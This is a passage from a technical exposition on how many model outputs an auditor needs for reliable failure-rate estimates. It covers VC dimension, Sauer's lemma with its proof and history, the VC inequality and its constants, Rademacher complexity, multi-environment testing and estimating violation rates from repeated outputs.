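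In these examples the VC dimension is close to the number of settings the auditor can adjust, but this isn't always true. If distance means the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, a test still has k + 1 settings, yet Do and colleagues show that the VC dimension is at least roughly 5k/3. For some other notions of distance it is infinite. They also show that even if the embeddings lie on a smooth low-dimensional surface, the surface's dimension alone doesn't bound the VC dimension of tests based on ordinary distance.

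Conjunctions are a finite example. Given k yes-or-no attributes, the auditor picks a subset and fails outputs that have every attribute in it. There are 2ᵏ such tests, and shattering d points takes at least 2ᵈ tests, so the VC dimension is at most k. It is exactly k because conjunctions shatter the set of k points in which the i-th point lacks only attribute i. A conjunction passes the i-th point exactly when it includes attribute i, so every pattern of passes and failures is possible.

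| The auditor fails an output if | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| its score is above a chosen cut-off | 1 |
| its score is in a chosen range | 2 |
| its score is in one of up to s chosen ranges | 2s |
| it has all of a chosen subset of k attributes | k |
| each of k quantities is in its own chosen range | 2k |
| a linear rule on k features is positive | k + 1 |
| its text contains a phrase from a blocklist of any length | infinite |

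To check the last row, suppose there are any number of responses, none of which contains another. The auditor can fail any subset of them, and pass the rest, by putting the full text of each response in that subset on the blocklist. Limiting the total length of the list makes the class finite again.

A family of tests with one adjustable setting can have infinite VC dimension. Suppose the possible responses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the setting a is a real number between 0 and 1. On response j, the test returns the j-th binary digit of a. For any finite set of responses and any pattern of 0s and 1s on them, some a has the digits that produce that pattern.

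If the dimension is infinite, no sample size is enough for every distribution. For any n, the class shatters some set of 100n points. If the model produces these points with equal probability, the class contains a test that fails exactly the sampled points. The same kind of test ruled out a guarantee for every conceivable test. Estimates may still converge for a particular model. Vapnik and Chervonenkis prove that they converge uniformly exactly when the expected logarithm of the number of patterns, divided by the sample size, tends to zero. A customer-service bot that sends only 50 stock replies meets this condition even with unlimited blocklists, because tests on the reply text produce at most 2⁵⁰ patterns on any sample. To rely on this, the auditor has to know that there are only 50 replies.

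### Sauer's lemma

The VC dimension describes the largest set on which every pattern occurs. Sauer's lemma uses this one number to limit the patterns on larger sets. If T has VC dimension d, then for every m

Π(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) = m!/(i!(m − i)!) is the number of ways to choose i of m points. For m ≥ d ≥ 1 there is a simpler bound,

Π(m) ≤ (em/d)ᵈ,

where e ≈ 2.718. With m = 10 and d = 3, the sum is 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176, out of 1,024 conceivable patterns. The simpler bound gives about 744. That is more than four times as large, but the sample size depends on the logarithm of the number of patterns, and the two logarithms are 5.2 and 6.6.

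The gap between Sauer's bound and 2ᵐ, which are 176 and 1,024 for d = 3 and m = 10, widens quickly as m grows. On 1,000 points, a class with d = 3 produces at most 166,667,501 patterns, whereas 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹. Their natural logarithms are 18.9 and 693. Either a class shatters sets of every size and Π(m) = 2ᵐ for all m, or its VC dimension is finite and Π(m) grows no faster than a fixed power of m.

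Some classes reach the bound exactly. An interval on m points picks out nothing or a run of consecutive points, and there are m(m + 1)/2 such runs. On 10 points this makes 55 + 1 = 56 patterns, which matches the 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 given by Sauer's lemma with d = 2. Other classes produce fewer patterns than the lemma allows. Linear rules on two features have d = 3, but on 10 points they produce at most 92 patterns, by a formula that Thomas Cover studied in the 1960s.

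The lemma can also help with finite lists. For example, Blumer and colleagues cite a lower bound implying that there are at least 2⁴⁹⁵⁰ different linear rules on 100 yes-or-no attributes, so ln N is at least 3,431. But the rules' VC dimension is at most 101, and on 10,000 points the logarithm of (em/d)ᵈ is about 565.

### The proof

Raskhodnikova (2025), in *Sublinear Algorithms*, proves the lemma by a method called shifting, which turns the induced family into a simpler family of the same size. We fix m points and describe each pattern by the set of points that fail, so the induced family is a collection F of subsets of the m points. We may assume m > d, since otherwise the sum in the lemma equals 2ᵐ and the bound holds trivially.

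To shift at point i, we replace each set A in F that contains i with A without i, unless that smaller set is already in F. We repeat this for every point until no set changes. The process must end, because each replacement removes a point from some set and no step adds one.

For example, the cut-off tests on three responses, numbered in increasing order of score, give the sets {}, {3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. Shifting at point 1 changes nothing, because {2, 3} is already present. Shifting at point 2 turns {1, 2, 3} into {1, 3}. Shifting at point 3 turns {2, 3} into {2} and {1, 3} into {1}. The final family is {}, {1}, {2} and {3}, which still has four sets, none with more than d = 1 element.

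The general proof needs three facts.

First, shifting doesn't change the number of sets. It removes i from a set only if the resulting set isn't already in the family, and two different sets that both contain i remain different when i is removed.

Second, the final family G contains every subset of each of its members. If A is in G and contains i, then A without i is also in G, because otherwise another shift would be possible. We can reach any subset of A by removing points one at a time, so G shatters each of its members.

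Third, shifting never creates a shattered set. Let F′ be the family after a shift at i, and suppose F′ shatters a set B. If i isn't in B, the shift doesn't change the patterns on B, so F shatters B too. Now suppose i is in B, and let R be any subset of B. We need a set in F whose intersection with B is R.

- If R contains i, then F′ has a set whose intersection with B is R. This set contains i. Shifting never adds i to a set, so the set was already in F.
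- If R doesn't contain i, then F′ has a set A whose intersection with B is R together with i. Since A still contains i after the shift, A without i must have been in F, and its intersection with B is R.

G shatters each of its members, so by the third fact F shatters them too, and none of them can have more than d points. There are C(m, 0) + … + C(m, d) subsets with at most d points, so G has at most that many sets. F has the same number of sets as G, which proves the lemma.

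To get the simpler bound, we multiply the sum by (d/m)ᵈ. Since d/m ≤ 1, we have (d/m)ᵈ ≤ (d/m)ⁱ for every i up to d, so the product is at most the sum of C(m, i)·(d/m)ⁱ over all i from 0 to m. By the binomial theorem, this larger sum equals (1 + d/m)ᵐ, which is at most eᵈ. Dividing by (d/m)ᵈ shows that the original sum is at most (em/d)ᵈ.

### Who discovered the lemma

Three groups found the result between the mid-1960s and 1972, for different reasons. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who worked on learning machines at the Institute of Automation and Remote Control in Moscow, had their results in draft by July 1966. They announced them in a short note, *The uniform convergence of frequencies of the appearance of events to their probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1968). Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013) observes that the note gives the combinatorial result without proof, most likely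 because of a three-page limit. The proof appeared in their 1971 paper.

Norbert Sauer's 1972 paper gives no motivation for the question except that Paul Erdős had passed it on. Sauer later told Bottou that he didn't know where Erdős had got it. Bottou suspects that the 1968 note had reached Erdős's circle, but says that this can't be established with certainty. Saharon Shelah came to the problem from mathematical logic. In *A Combinatorial Problem* (1972), he credits the result to Micha Perles and himself, and adds that Sauer proved it later and independently. According to *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma*, two mathematicians looked for the statement in Shelah's work and couldn't find it until Richard Dudley located it beside a definition.

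The sum in the 1971 proof has one more term than Sauer's, C(m, d + 1). For m = 10 and d = 3, the 1971 bound is fewer than 386 patterns, and Sauer's is at most 176. The difference has little effect on sample sizes.

### Combined tests

Auditors often build tests out of simpler ones, such as "the toxicity score is above c and the response is longer than k words". Let H and G be two classes of tests. On any m points, the pattern of "h and g" depends only on the pattern of h and the pattern of g. The number of combined patterns is therefore at most the number of pairs:

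Π(m) for "h and g" ≤ Π_H(m) · Π_G(m).

The same holds for "h or g", "h but not g" and any other fixed way of combining two verdicts. If G consists of a single test, its growth function is 1, so combining it with another family doesn't increase the number of patterns. This is the case, for example, when an auditor adds "and the answer is wrong" to each of a family of subgroup tests.

When a fixed formula combines s tests from a class of dimension d, the product rule and Sauer's lemma give Π(m) ≤ (em/d)^(ds) for the combined class when m ≥ d. Once this bound is smaller than 2ᵐ, the combined class can't shatter m points. Blumer and colleagues use this to show that joining s tests by "and", or by "or", gives a class of dimension less than 2ds·log₂(3s), which is the sum of the individual dimensions, ds, times a factor logarithmic in s. For five linear rules on 20 features, d = 21 and the bound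 is about 820.

If the auditor also chooses how to combine the tests, the number of patterns is multiplied by the number of possible formulas. *The VC-Dimension of Queries and Selectivity Estimation Through Sampling* (2011) gives a bound of 3ds·log₂(ds) for s tests joined by any mixture of "and" and "or", when d is at least 2. In the example with five linear rules, the bound is about 2,115.

For a long time it was unclear whether the logarithmic factor was necessary. It isn't for linear rules on two features, since the dimension of s rules joined by "and" is exactly 2s + 1. It is also unnecessary for classes with d = 1, because a union of s tests from such a class has dimension at most s, as *Exact VC-Dimensions of Certain Geometric Set Systems* (2025) recounts. *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* (Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa, 2018) proved that the factor is necessary for linear rules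 on four or more features, where the dimension of s rules joined by "and" or "or" grows in proportion to k·s·log s. Many researchers had expected that linear rules in general could do without the factor, and several papers had assumed it. Because of this result, an auditor who fails an output if any of s linear detectors fires can't use the number of weights as the dimension.

In practice, it is often better to work with the growth functions directly, without computing the combined dimension. Suppose a test requires five different scores to exceed five chosen cut-offs. Each cut-off contributes a factor of m + 1, so there are at most (m + 1)⁵ patterns on m points. For 10,000 points, the logarithm of this is about 46. Blumer and colleagues' formula with d = 1 and s = 5 gives an upper bound of 39 on the dimension. Putting 39 into Sauer's lemma gives a logarithm of about 255, which would make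 the required sample several times larger than necessary. The true dimension is 5. No six points can be shattered, because at most five of them are needed to include a lowest point for each score. If all five scores exceed their cut-offs at these points, they also do so at every other point, so no test can separate these points from the rest.

If the auditor may use any test from H or any test from G, the growth function of the pooled class is at most the sum of the two growth functions. Combining a test from H with a test from G gives a bound that is their product instead. *Complexity of Clique-Guarded First-Order Logic with Counting* (2026) states that if H and G have VC dimensions d₁ and d₂, the pooled class has dimension at most d₁ + d₂ + 1. This follows from Sauer's lemma. On m = d₁ + d₂ + 2 points, H produces at most as many patterns as there are subsets with d₁ or fewer points. G produces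 at most as many as there are subsets with d₂ or fewer points, which is also the number of subsets with d₁ + 2 or more. Together these counts leave out the subsets with exactly d₁ + 1 points, so the total is less than 2ᵐ.

### The model's size does not enter

These definitions do not depend on the model. Π(m) is a maximum over all sets of m input-output pairs, including pairs the model would never produce. The model affects only how likely each pair is to appear in the sample. The calculation therefore does not use a fixed model's parameter count, and it is the same whether or not the model is random.

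In the audits of Kearns and colleagues, each observation consists of a person's protected attributes, the true outcome and the classifier's decision, which may be random. The auditor doesn't need to see the other features that the classifier used, or even know that they exist. The relevant VC dimension is that of the class of groups, which are defined as functions of the protected attributes.

A network's size can matter if the network is part of the test. Suppose the auditor uses a judge model that assigns scores. If the judge is frozen before the audit and the auditor chooses only the cut-off, d = 1, however large the judge is. If the auditor instead trains the judge on the audit sample, every setting of its weights is a possible test. A judge with a million adjustable 16-bit weights can represent at most 2^(16,000,000) tests, so counting alone gives only d ≤ 16 million. Training only a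 linear rule on 4,096 features from a frozen network gives d = 4,097.

Those features may be internal activations of the model under audit, provided they are a fixed function of the input and output. The model's width then affects the VC dimension, because it determines the number of features k, but the number of layers and the total number of parameters don't.

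## The sample size that covers every test in a family

Sauer's lemma limits the number of patterns on a sample, but an auditor can't simply put that number into the union bound. Tests with the same pattern can have different true rates, as the toxicity cut-offs showed. The union bound also requires a list of tests fixed before sampling, whereas the induced family depends on the sample.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved both problems with the ghost sample, which exists only in the proof.

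### The ghost sample replaces the true rate

Suppose the auditor draws n more outputs in the same way, and let F̂′(t) be the failure rate of test t on this ghost sample. The real sample is bad if some test t in T has |F̂(t) − F(t)| > ε. If the real sample is bad, let t* be one such test.

The choice of t* depends on the real sample but not on the ghost sample. For the ghost sample, t* is therefore an ordinary test chosen in advance. The variance of F̂′(t*) is at most 1/(4n), so by Chebyshev's inequality F̂′(t*) misses F(t*) by more than ε/2 with probability at most 1/(nε²). This is at most one half once n ≥ 2/ε², or 800 outputs for ε = 0.05. Whenever the ghost rate doesn't miss, the two observed rates differ by more than ε/2. Therefore

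Pr[some t in T has |F̂(t) − F(t)| > ε] ≤ 2·Pr[some t in T has |F̂(t) − F̂′(t)| > ε/2].

The right-hand side involves only 2n points. Two tests with the same pattern on those points have the same real rate and the same ghost rate, so we need to consider only one test per pattern.

### Coin flips replace the random sample

Next, we pair each real output with the ghost output in the same position. For each pair, we flip a fair coin and swap the two outputs if it lands heads. All 2n outputs are independent draws from the same distribution, so the swaps don't change the probability of any event. We can therefore hold the 2n points fixed and treat the coins as the only source of chance. There are at most Π(2n) patterns on the fixed points, and they don't depend on the coin flips, so we can apply the union bound to them.

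For one pattern, the difference between the two rates after the swaps is

F̂(t) − F̂′(t) = (1/n)·[σ₁a₁ + … + σₙaₙ],

where aᵢ = t(zᵢ) − t(zᵢ′) is −1, 0 or 1, and the coin sets σᵢ to +1 or −1. Pairs with two equal verdicts contribute nothing. Suppose, for example, that n = 100, that a test fails 30 real outputs and 10 ghost outputs, and that no pair contains two failures. Forty pairs then matter, and the rates differ by 0.2. For the coins to produce a gap at least that large, 30 or more of the 40 must favour the same side, which happens about 0.2 per cent of the time.

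The general bound follows the proof for a single test. If aᵢ is 1 or −1, the mean of exp(λσᵢaᵢ) is (exp(λ) + exp(−λ))/2. Comparing the two power series term by term shows that this is at most exp(λ²/2). If aᵢ = 0, the mean is 1. So for any s > 0, the chance that the difference exceeds s is at most exp(−λns + nλ²/2), which is smallest at λ = s, where it equals exp(−ns²/2). With s = ε/2 and both directions counted, one pattern has a chance of at most 2·exp(−nε²/8). The union bound over the patterns multiplies this by Π(2n), and the ghost-sample step multiplies it by 2:

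Pr[some t in T has |F̂(t) − F(t)| > ε] ≤ 4·Π(2n)·exp(−nε²/8).

Statisticians call this the VC inequality. Vapnik and Chervonenkis shuffled all 2n points instead of swapping pairs, and omitted the last estimate, calling it "a simple but long computation". Lin and Abu-Mostafa write out that step in *Proof of the VC Inequality* (2008). Raskhodnikova uses coin swaps for tests that show no failures, where the required sample size grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

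### What the constants cost

Take a class with d = 10 and set ε = δ = 0.05. Sauer's lemma gives Π(2n) ≤ (2en/d)ᵈ, so the auditor needs

n ≥ (8/ε²)·[10·ln(2en/10) + ln(4/0.05)].

Since n appears on both sides, we solve for it by repeated substitution. At n = 408,000, the first term in the brackets is about 123.1 and the second is 4.4, and the right-hand side is almost exactly 408,000. Covering every test in the family therefore needs about 408,000 outputs, compared with 738 for a single test.

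Most of the difference comes from the exponent, which is 2nε² for one test, 16 times the nε²/8 for the family. One factor of 4 arises because the proof reserves half of ε for the ghost sample's own error, and the exponent depends on the square of ε. The other arises because each term σᵢaᵢ ranges from −1 to 1, twice the width of the interval for a single verdict. The table gives the sample size the formula would require if each source of the difference could be removed separately.

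| Cost | Reason for it | Outputs needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| One factor of 2 in front | The ghost rate may itself miss the true rate | 405,500 |
| Π(2n) instead of Π(n) | The patterns cover both samples | 383,800 |
| nε²/8 instead of 2nε² | Half of ε is set aside, and the terms have a wider range | 19,400 |

The other leading factor of 2 covers estimated rates that are too high as well as too low, and it also appears in the bound for one test. Replacing the simplified form of Sauer's lemma with the exact sum of binomial coefficients reduces the required sample size only to about 401,000.

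Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021) recover most of the loss with a better proof in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*. They avoid setting aside half of ε by using the fact that a ghost rate is at least as high as the true rate with probability above one quarter, unless the true rate is tiny. So if the real sample understates a failure rate by more than ε, the ghost rate exceeds the real sample's rate by the full ε at least a quarter of the time. They also let the ghost sample be larger than the real one, which adds no work for the auditor because nobody ever draws it.

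Suppose the ghost sample is k times as large as the real sample. If we apply their argument in both directions, with a standard tail bound for draws without replacement in place of their exact calculation, the failure probability is at most

8·Π((k + 1)n)·exp(−2nε²·k/(k + 1)).

As k grows, the exponent approaches its value for a single test, while the larger growth function adds only to the logarithm. In the example, the best k is about 12, and the auditor needs about 26,000 outputs. So at least 380,000 of the original 408,000 outputs were required only because of how the bound was proved.

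Even 26,000 may be far more than necessary. Suppose a model gives one of ten responses with equal probability, and the test class contains all 1,024 sets of responses, so that d = 10. By a normal approximation, about 1,200 outputs keep all 1,024 observed rates within five percentage points of the true rates 95 per cent of the time. Other classes with d = 10 can need more. An auditor who knows only that d = 10 has to plan for the worst of them, which needs somewhere between 1,200 and 26,000 outputs.

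### The sharp order and chaining

In the VC inequality, n/d is roughly proportional to 1/ε², apart from logarithms, so ln(2en/d) grows like ln(1/ε). The required sample is therefore of order (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε². Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, recount how work by Dudley, Haussler and Talagrand removed the extra logarithm. The sharp worst-case order is

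(d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

The logarithm arises because the union bound counts nearly identical tests separately. On a large sample, most patterns differ from some other pattern on only a few points, and tests that nearly agree have nearly the same error. Dudley's chaining method uses this fact.

For each j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, choose a set of representative patterns such that every pattern agrees with some representative on all but a fraction 2⁻ʲ of the points. Haussler proved that (C·2ʲ)ᵈ representatives are enough, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on n. The error of any test is then the error of its coarsest representative plus a series of corrections, each of which moves from one representative to the next finer one. A correction at level j involves only about a fraction 2⁻ʲ of the points, so its typical size is about √(2⁻ʲ/n). A union bound over all corrections at that level multiplies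 this by about √(dj). Up to a constant, the total error is therefore at most

√(d/n)·[√(1/2) + √(2/4) + √(3/8) + √(4/16) + …].

Finer levels have more representatives, but the corrections shrink fast enough to outweigh the increase. The sum in brackets converges to about 4.1, so the error is at most a constant times √(d/n).

That constant is large in published bounds. *Fully explicit large deviation inequalities for empirical processes* (2015) bounds the expected largest error with a formula in which d is multiplied by 1,015. If we add the usual allowance for chance at δ = 0.05, the example with d = 10 needs about 8.7 million outputs. A later bound in *Robust estimation of a regression function in exponential families* (2020) has leading constants of 4.74 and 90, and lowers this to about 576,000. Both figures exceed the 408,000 from the older proof. Leboeuf and colleagues compared another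 chaining bound with a version of Vapnik's inequality and found that chaining gives the smaller error only once there are about 10³³⁵·d samples. Chaining shows how the required sample size grows, but an auditor who has to choose one should use the ghost-sample bound with good constants.

The matching lower bound applies to every method of estimation. Suppose the class shatters d responses, and the model gives them with almost equal probability, some being more frequent than others by a relative amount proportional to ε. Because the class contains every set of these responses, an auditor who can estimate all the failure rates to within ε can also tell, for most responses, whether they are among the frequent ones. Each response appears about n/d times in the sample, and detecting a relative difference of ε takes about 1/ε² appearances, so n must be at least of order d/ε². The term ln(1/δ)/ε²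 is necessary even for one test, because an auditor needs about that many outputs to distinguish a rate of 1/2 + ε from 1/2 − ε with an error probability of δ.

The same order holds for tests that return a score between 0 and 1 if d is instead the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ. This is the size of the largest set of points on which the scoring rules produce every high-low pattern, with a gap of at least γ between high and low at each point. It doesn't capture differences finer than γ, so the auditor can aim only for an error of γ + ε. Earlier results achieved either this error with extra logarithms in the sample size, or the sharp sample size with a multiple of γ in the error. Alon and colleagues proved in October 2026 that a sample size of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² is enough for an error of γ + ε.

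### A measure computed from the data

The growth function is a maximum over all possible samples, and the actual sample may have far fewer patterns. Rademacher complexity measures the class on the sample that the auditor drew. Give each of the n outputs a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the test whose failures best match the plus signs. Averaged over the random signs, the quality of the best match is

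R̂ = E[max over t in T of (1/n)·(σ₁t(z₁) + … + σₙt(zₙ))].

A class that can match random signs well can also fit the accidents of a sample. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* gives an upper bound on every true rate in terms of R̂. If we apply it to failures and to passes, then with probability at least 1 − δ every test in T satisfies

|F̂(t) − F(t)| ≤ 2R̂ + 3·√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)).

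For cut-offs on a toxicity score, R̂ is about 0.8/√n if all the scores differ. The bound then requires about 14,600 outputs at ε = δ = 0.05, while the VC inequality with Π(2n) = 2n + 1 requires about 50,900. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which works only for nested tests like these, requires 738 outputs. Most of the 14,600 comes from the second term of the bound, which doesn't depend on the class.

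Rademacher complexity helps most when the data are simpler than the class. For the customer-service bot with 50 stock replies and unlimited blocklists, the VC inequality gives no guarantee unless the auditor knows in advance how many replies there are. For any sample from this bot, R̂ is at most about √(50/(2πn)), because the best-matching blocklist can only choose which of the 50 replies to fail. About 40,700 outputs give an accuracy of five points, and the auditor can learn from the sample itself that the replies repeat.

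To compute R̂, however, the auditor has to find the best-matching test for each set of random signs. This takes one pass through the sorted scores for cut-offs, but nobody can search all 10²⁵⁰ candidate 50-token prompts to a judge model. A partial search could miss the best match and make R̂ too small, and the guarantee would fail.

### Evidence from software testing

Researchers in software engineering have checked a related bound against real programs. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, asked how many random tests a program needs before further tests stop reaching new code. They recorded which statements each test executed and treated the question as one of learning a rule: some statements always run, some never run, and the rest may do either. With s statements there are 3ˢ such rules. The rule inferred from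 the tests never contradicts them, so the researchers could use the formula for a finite class with no observed errors,

n ≥ (s·ln 3 + ln(1/δ))/ε.

This is not the VC inequality, and they remark that bounds based on the VC dimension tend to be much looser.

Their small example is a program that classifies triangles by their side lengths and has 16 blocks of code. For ε = δ = 0.1, the formula requires 199 tests. After three tests, the inferred rule contained one mistake, namely that the line for equilateral triangles never runs, and test 112 corrected it. Only one random triangle in a hundred is equilateral when side lengths are drawn from 1 to 10, so the rule was already within the 10 per cent tolerance after three tests. But this was a single run, and the 199 tests have to allow for unlucky runs and for every other program with 16 blocks.

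The larger study covered 7,198 Java classes. For each class, the researchers compared a test set of the size given by the formula with one twice as large. The doubled set covered 0.3 per cent more statements on average, and the difference was within 10 per cent of the statements for 99.7 per cent of classes. The 22 exceptions were mostly larger classes, and the researchers suspect they contain code that only very rare inputs reach. These results support using the formula as a stopping rule, but they are weaker evidence that it is loose, because the study didn't try test sets smaller than the formula required.

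### When the features are independent

The lower bound of order d/ε² assumes the distribution could be anything, so an auditor who knows something about it may need much less data. Suppose each record has 20 independent yes-or-no attributes, and the test class contains every set of attribute profiles. The class shatters all 1,048,576 profiles, so d = 1,048,576. If all profiles are equally likely, the auditor needs about 67 million records to bring the average largest error in the observed rates down to 0.05.

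But the frequencies of the 20 attributes determine this distribution. The auditor can estimate each frequency to within 0.0025, multiply them to get the probability of every profile, and add up the profiles that fail a test. The error in the estimated failure rate is then at most 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05 for every test at once. By the formula for a list of 20 tests, estimating the frequencies this precisely takes about 535,000 records.

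Holzman, Moran and Shlimovich (2026), in *Uniform Laws of Large Numbers in Product Spaces*, determine when such savings are possible. They define the linear VC dimension g as the size of the largest shattered set whose points agree in every coordinate except one. For a fixed number k of independent coordinates, some method can estimate all the rates in a class if and only if g is finite, and a sample of order k²·(g + ln(1/δ))/ε² is enough. Suppose each test fails the outputs whose features lie in some convex region of the plane. The class of all such tests shatters any number of points on a circle, so its VC dimension is infinite. But a convex region meets a horizontal or vertical line in an interval, so g = 2.

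The plain observed rate can be far from the true rate even when g is finite. In one example, there are a million customers and a million products, and every pair is equally likely. The family contains every test that assigns each customer a different product and fails the assigned pairs. Here g = 1. In a sample of 100 pairs, there is about a 99 per cent chance that no customer or product repeats, and then some test fails all 100 pairs. That test has an observed rate of 100 per cent but a true rate of one in a million.

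Holzman and colleagues instead use an estimator that splits the sample in two. For each coordinate, it collects the values that appear in the first part, then forms a grid of all their combinations, including those that never occurred together. They prove that, with high probability, tests that agree on the whole grid have nearly equal true failure rates. The auditor picks one test from each group of agreeing tests, measures its failure rate on the second part, and uses that rate for the whole group.

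The theorem also allows weak dependence between coordinates, which an audit needs because the model's output depends on the input. Any event with probability at least α must keep some minimum probability, which depends only on α, when each coordinate is drawn independently. A yes-or-no decision on independent features meets this condition, with a minimum of α²/4. However, the general upper bound on the sample size grows faster than exponentially with the number of coordinates, so it is of little use for free text, which has hundreds of strongly dependent words.

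### Many environments and claims without exceptions

All of these bounds concern many tests on one distribution of inputs. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, instead consider one randomised model and one measure of failure across N environments, each with its own input distribution. At ε = δ = 0.05, 50 tests on one stream of requests need about 1,520 outputs, while one test on 50 unrelated streams needs about 1,520 from each, or 76,000 in total. The paper proves that a sample of order N/ε² is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the auditor only wants to know the failure rate in the worst environment.

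Overlap between the environments reduces the number of samples the auditor needs. The auditor can draw inputs from one common distribution q and estimate the failure rate in environment p by multiplying the result for each input z by p(z)/q(z) and averaging. This average has the right mean, but its variance is large if p often produces inputs that are rare under q. Wu and colleagues measure this with the χ² divergence, the mean of (p(z)/q(z) − 1)² when z comes from q. Let v be the largest divergence over all the environments when q is chosen to make that maximum as small as possible. Then a sample of order (1 + v)·ln(N/δ)/ε² is enough.

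If each environment consists of half of a common pool of inputs, every weight is 0 or 2 and v is at most 1, however many environments there are. The sample size then grows only with ln N, as it does for a list of tests, and this logarithm has been shown to be necessary. If the environments don't overlap at all, v = N − 1 and the method no longer reduces the sample size. The method also requires the auditor to know the ratios p(z)/q(z), which is realistic when the auditor designed the environments but not when they are, for example, the prompts that users in different countries write.

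Their other result concerns rule-like claims, such as that a model adds any two numbers correctly. Suppose an input has b bits and the auditor wants to know, to within M, how many inputs the model fails on. The model may be perfect, or it may fail on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. A very small circuit can produce either behaviour. Wu and colleagues show that an auditor who makes no more than 2ᵇ⁻²/(2M + 1) queries can't reliably tell the two apart, even if each query can depend on earlier answers. For two 32-bit numbers, b = 64, and with M = 1,000 even two million billion queries are too few.

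This is consistent with uniform convergence. A block of 2,001 failures among 2⁶⁴ inputs gives a failure rate of about 10⁻¹⁶, so an estimate of zero is accurate to within any ε an auditor would choose. A sample can support a claim about the failure rate, but it can't show that there are no failures unless the auditor knows something about how the model's errors are distributed. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which return whether the number of 1s in some fixed set of positions is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the auditor knows that the model computes some parity function, they can detect a wrong one from 20 random inputs with a probability of more than 99.9999 per cent.

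## Estimating how often the failure probability exceeds a limit

A regulator who limits every applicant's chance of a wrongful rejection to 15 per cent needs to know the violation rate rather than the average failure rate. For one fixed test, p(x) is the failure probability on input x, and the violation rate V(α) is the fraction of inputs with p(x) > α. The auditor of a black-box model can only estimate p(x) by running the model on x repeatedly. Repeating the runs for each sampled input can multiply the number of model calls by several hundred.

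### What repeated outputs reveal

If no input comes up twice and nothing in the inputs shows which are risky, one output per input can't distinguish the even model (0.10 on every input) from the uneven one (0.20 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest). Two outputs per input can, because both fail on 1 per cent of inputs for the even model and 2 per cent for the uneven one. A third model fails with probability 0.30 on a fifth of the inputs and 0.05 on the rest. It also fails 10 per cent of the time on average, and both outputs fail on 2 per cent of inputs, so two outputs per input can't distinguish it from the uneven model, even though V(0.15) is 0.2 for the third model and 0.5 for the uneven one. Three outputs per input can distinguish them, because all three fail on 0.40 per cent of inputs for the uneven model and 0.55 per cent for the third.

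*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) shows that, for every k, different distributions of p(x) can have the same averages of p(x), p(x)², …, p(x)ᵏ over the inputs. The distribution of the number of failures among k outputs depends only on these averages, so failure counts can't distinguish between them. The paper proves that no method can guarantee an expected error in V(α), averaged over all limits α from 0 to 1, of 1/(4k) or less. With 20 outputs per input, this bound is 1.25 percentage points, however many inputs are drawn.

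### Nested sampling and the sandwich inequality

In a nested design, the auditor draws n inputs and runs the model k times on each. Let p̂(x) be the share of the k outputs for input x that fail. The auditor flags x if p̂(x) > α, and V̂ is the share of the n inputs flagged.

Some flags will be wrong, but the one-sided Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality bounds how often this happens for inputs whose failure probability is some distance from the limit. For a margin Δ > 0, let η = exp(−2kΔ²).

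- If p(x) > α + Δ, the auditor misses x only if p̂(x) is more than Δ too low, which has probability at most η.
- If p(x) ≤ α − Δ, the auditor flags x only if p̂(x) is more than Δ too high, which also has probability at most η.

For inputs between these bounds, the chance of a flag could be anything. Now average over the random input. Inputs above α + Δ contribute at least V(α + Δ)·(1 − η) to the expected share of flags. Inputs above α − Δ contribute at most V(α − Δ), and all the others together add at most η. Therefore

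V(α + Δ) − η ≤ E[V̂] ≤ V(α − Δ) + η.

Flags on different inputs are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them. With probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−2nε²),

V(α + Δ) − η − ε ≤ V̂ ≤ V(α − Δ) + η + ε.

For Δ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, the auditor needs k = ln(100)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 921 outputs per input. An auditor who wants to name the violating inputs as well as estimate their share needs more outputs. By the union bound, the auditor needs about 2,119 outputs per input for the estimates on 1,000 inputs to all be within 0.05 of the truth at once with 95 per cent confidence, the same number as for a list of 1,000 tests. Priami uses a union bound of this kind to compare many pairs of prompts.

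A sample of 921 outputs is enough for any value of α. At α = 0.15 the results vary less than the bound assumes, so about 350 outputs are enough to keep the chance of a wrong flag below 1 per cent when the failure probability is outside the margin.

Published evaluations often stop much earlier. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sampled up to 100 outputs per prompt and found diminishing returns beyond about 20 to 50. But with 50 outputs and α = 0.15, the auditor would miss an input with a failure probability of 0.20 about 19 per cent of the time, and would wrongly flag one with a failure probability of 0.10 about 12 per cent of the time. Smaller limits need even more outputs. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) notes that with k samples per problem, a pass rate below 1/k will probably look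 like zero, and its experiments used at least 16,384 samples per problem. The same is true of failure rates, and very low limits need estimators designed for rare failures.

For pairs of inputs, such as Alice and Bob, the auditor estimates two probabilities and takes the difference. The chance that this difference is off by more than Δ in one direction is at most exp(−kΔ²), so the auditor needs about 1,842 outputs for each person instead of 921. The auditor doesn't need these samples if they know the weights of the mixture and can compute both probabilities exactly.

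### Why the margin is unavoidable

Suppose one model fails with probability 0.149 on every input and another with probability 0.151. At α = 0.15, their true violation rates are 0 and 1. With 921 outputs per input, the auditor flags about 45 per cent of inputs for the first model and 52 per cent for the second, so both estimates are off by nearly 50 percentage points. More outputs would help with these two models, but the auditor would need about 100 times as many if the probabilities were 0.1499 and 0.1501, and no fixed number of outputs per input, k, is enough for every model.

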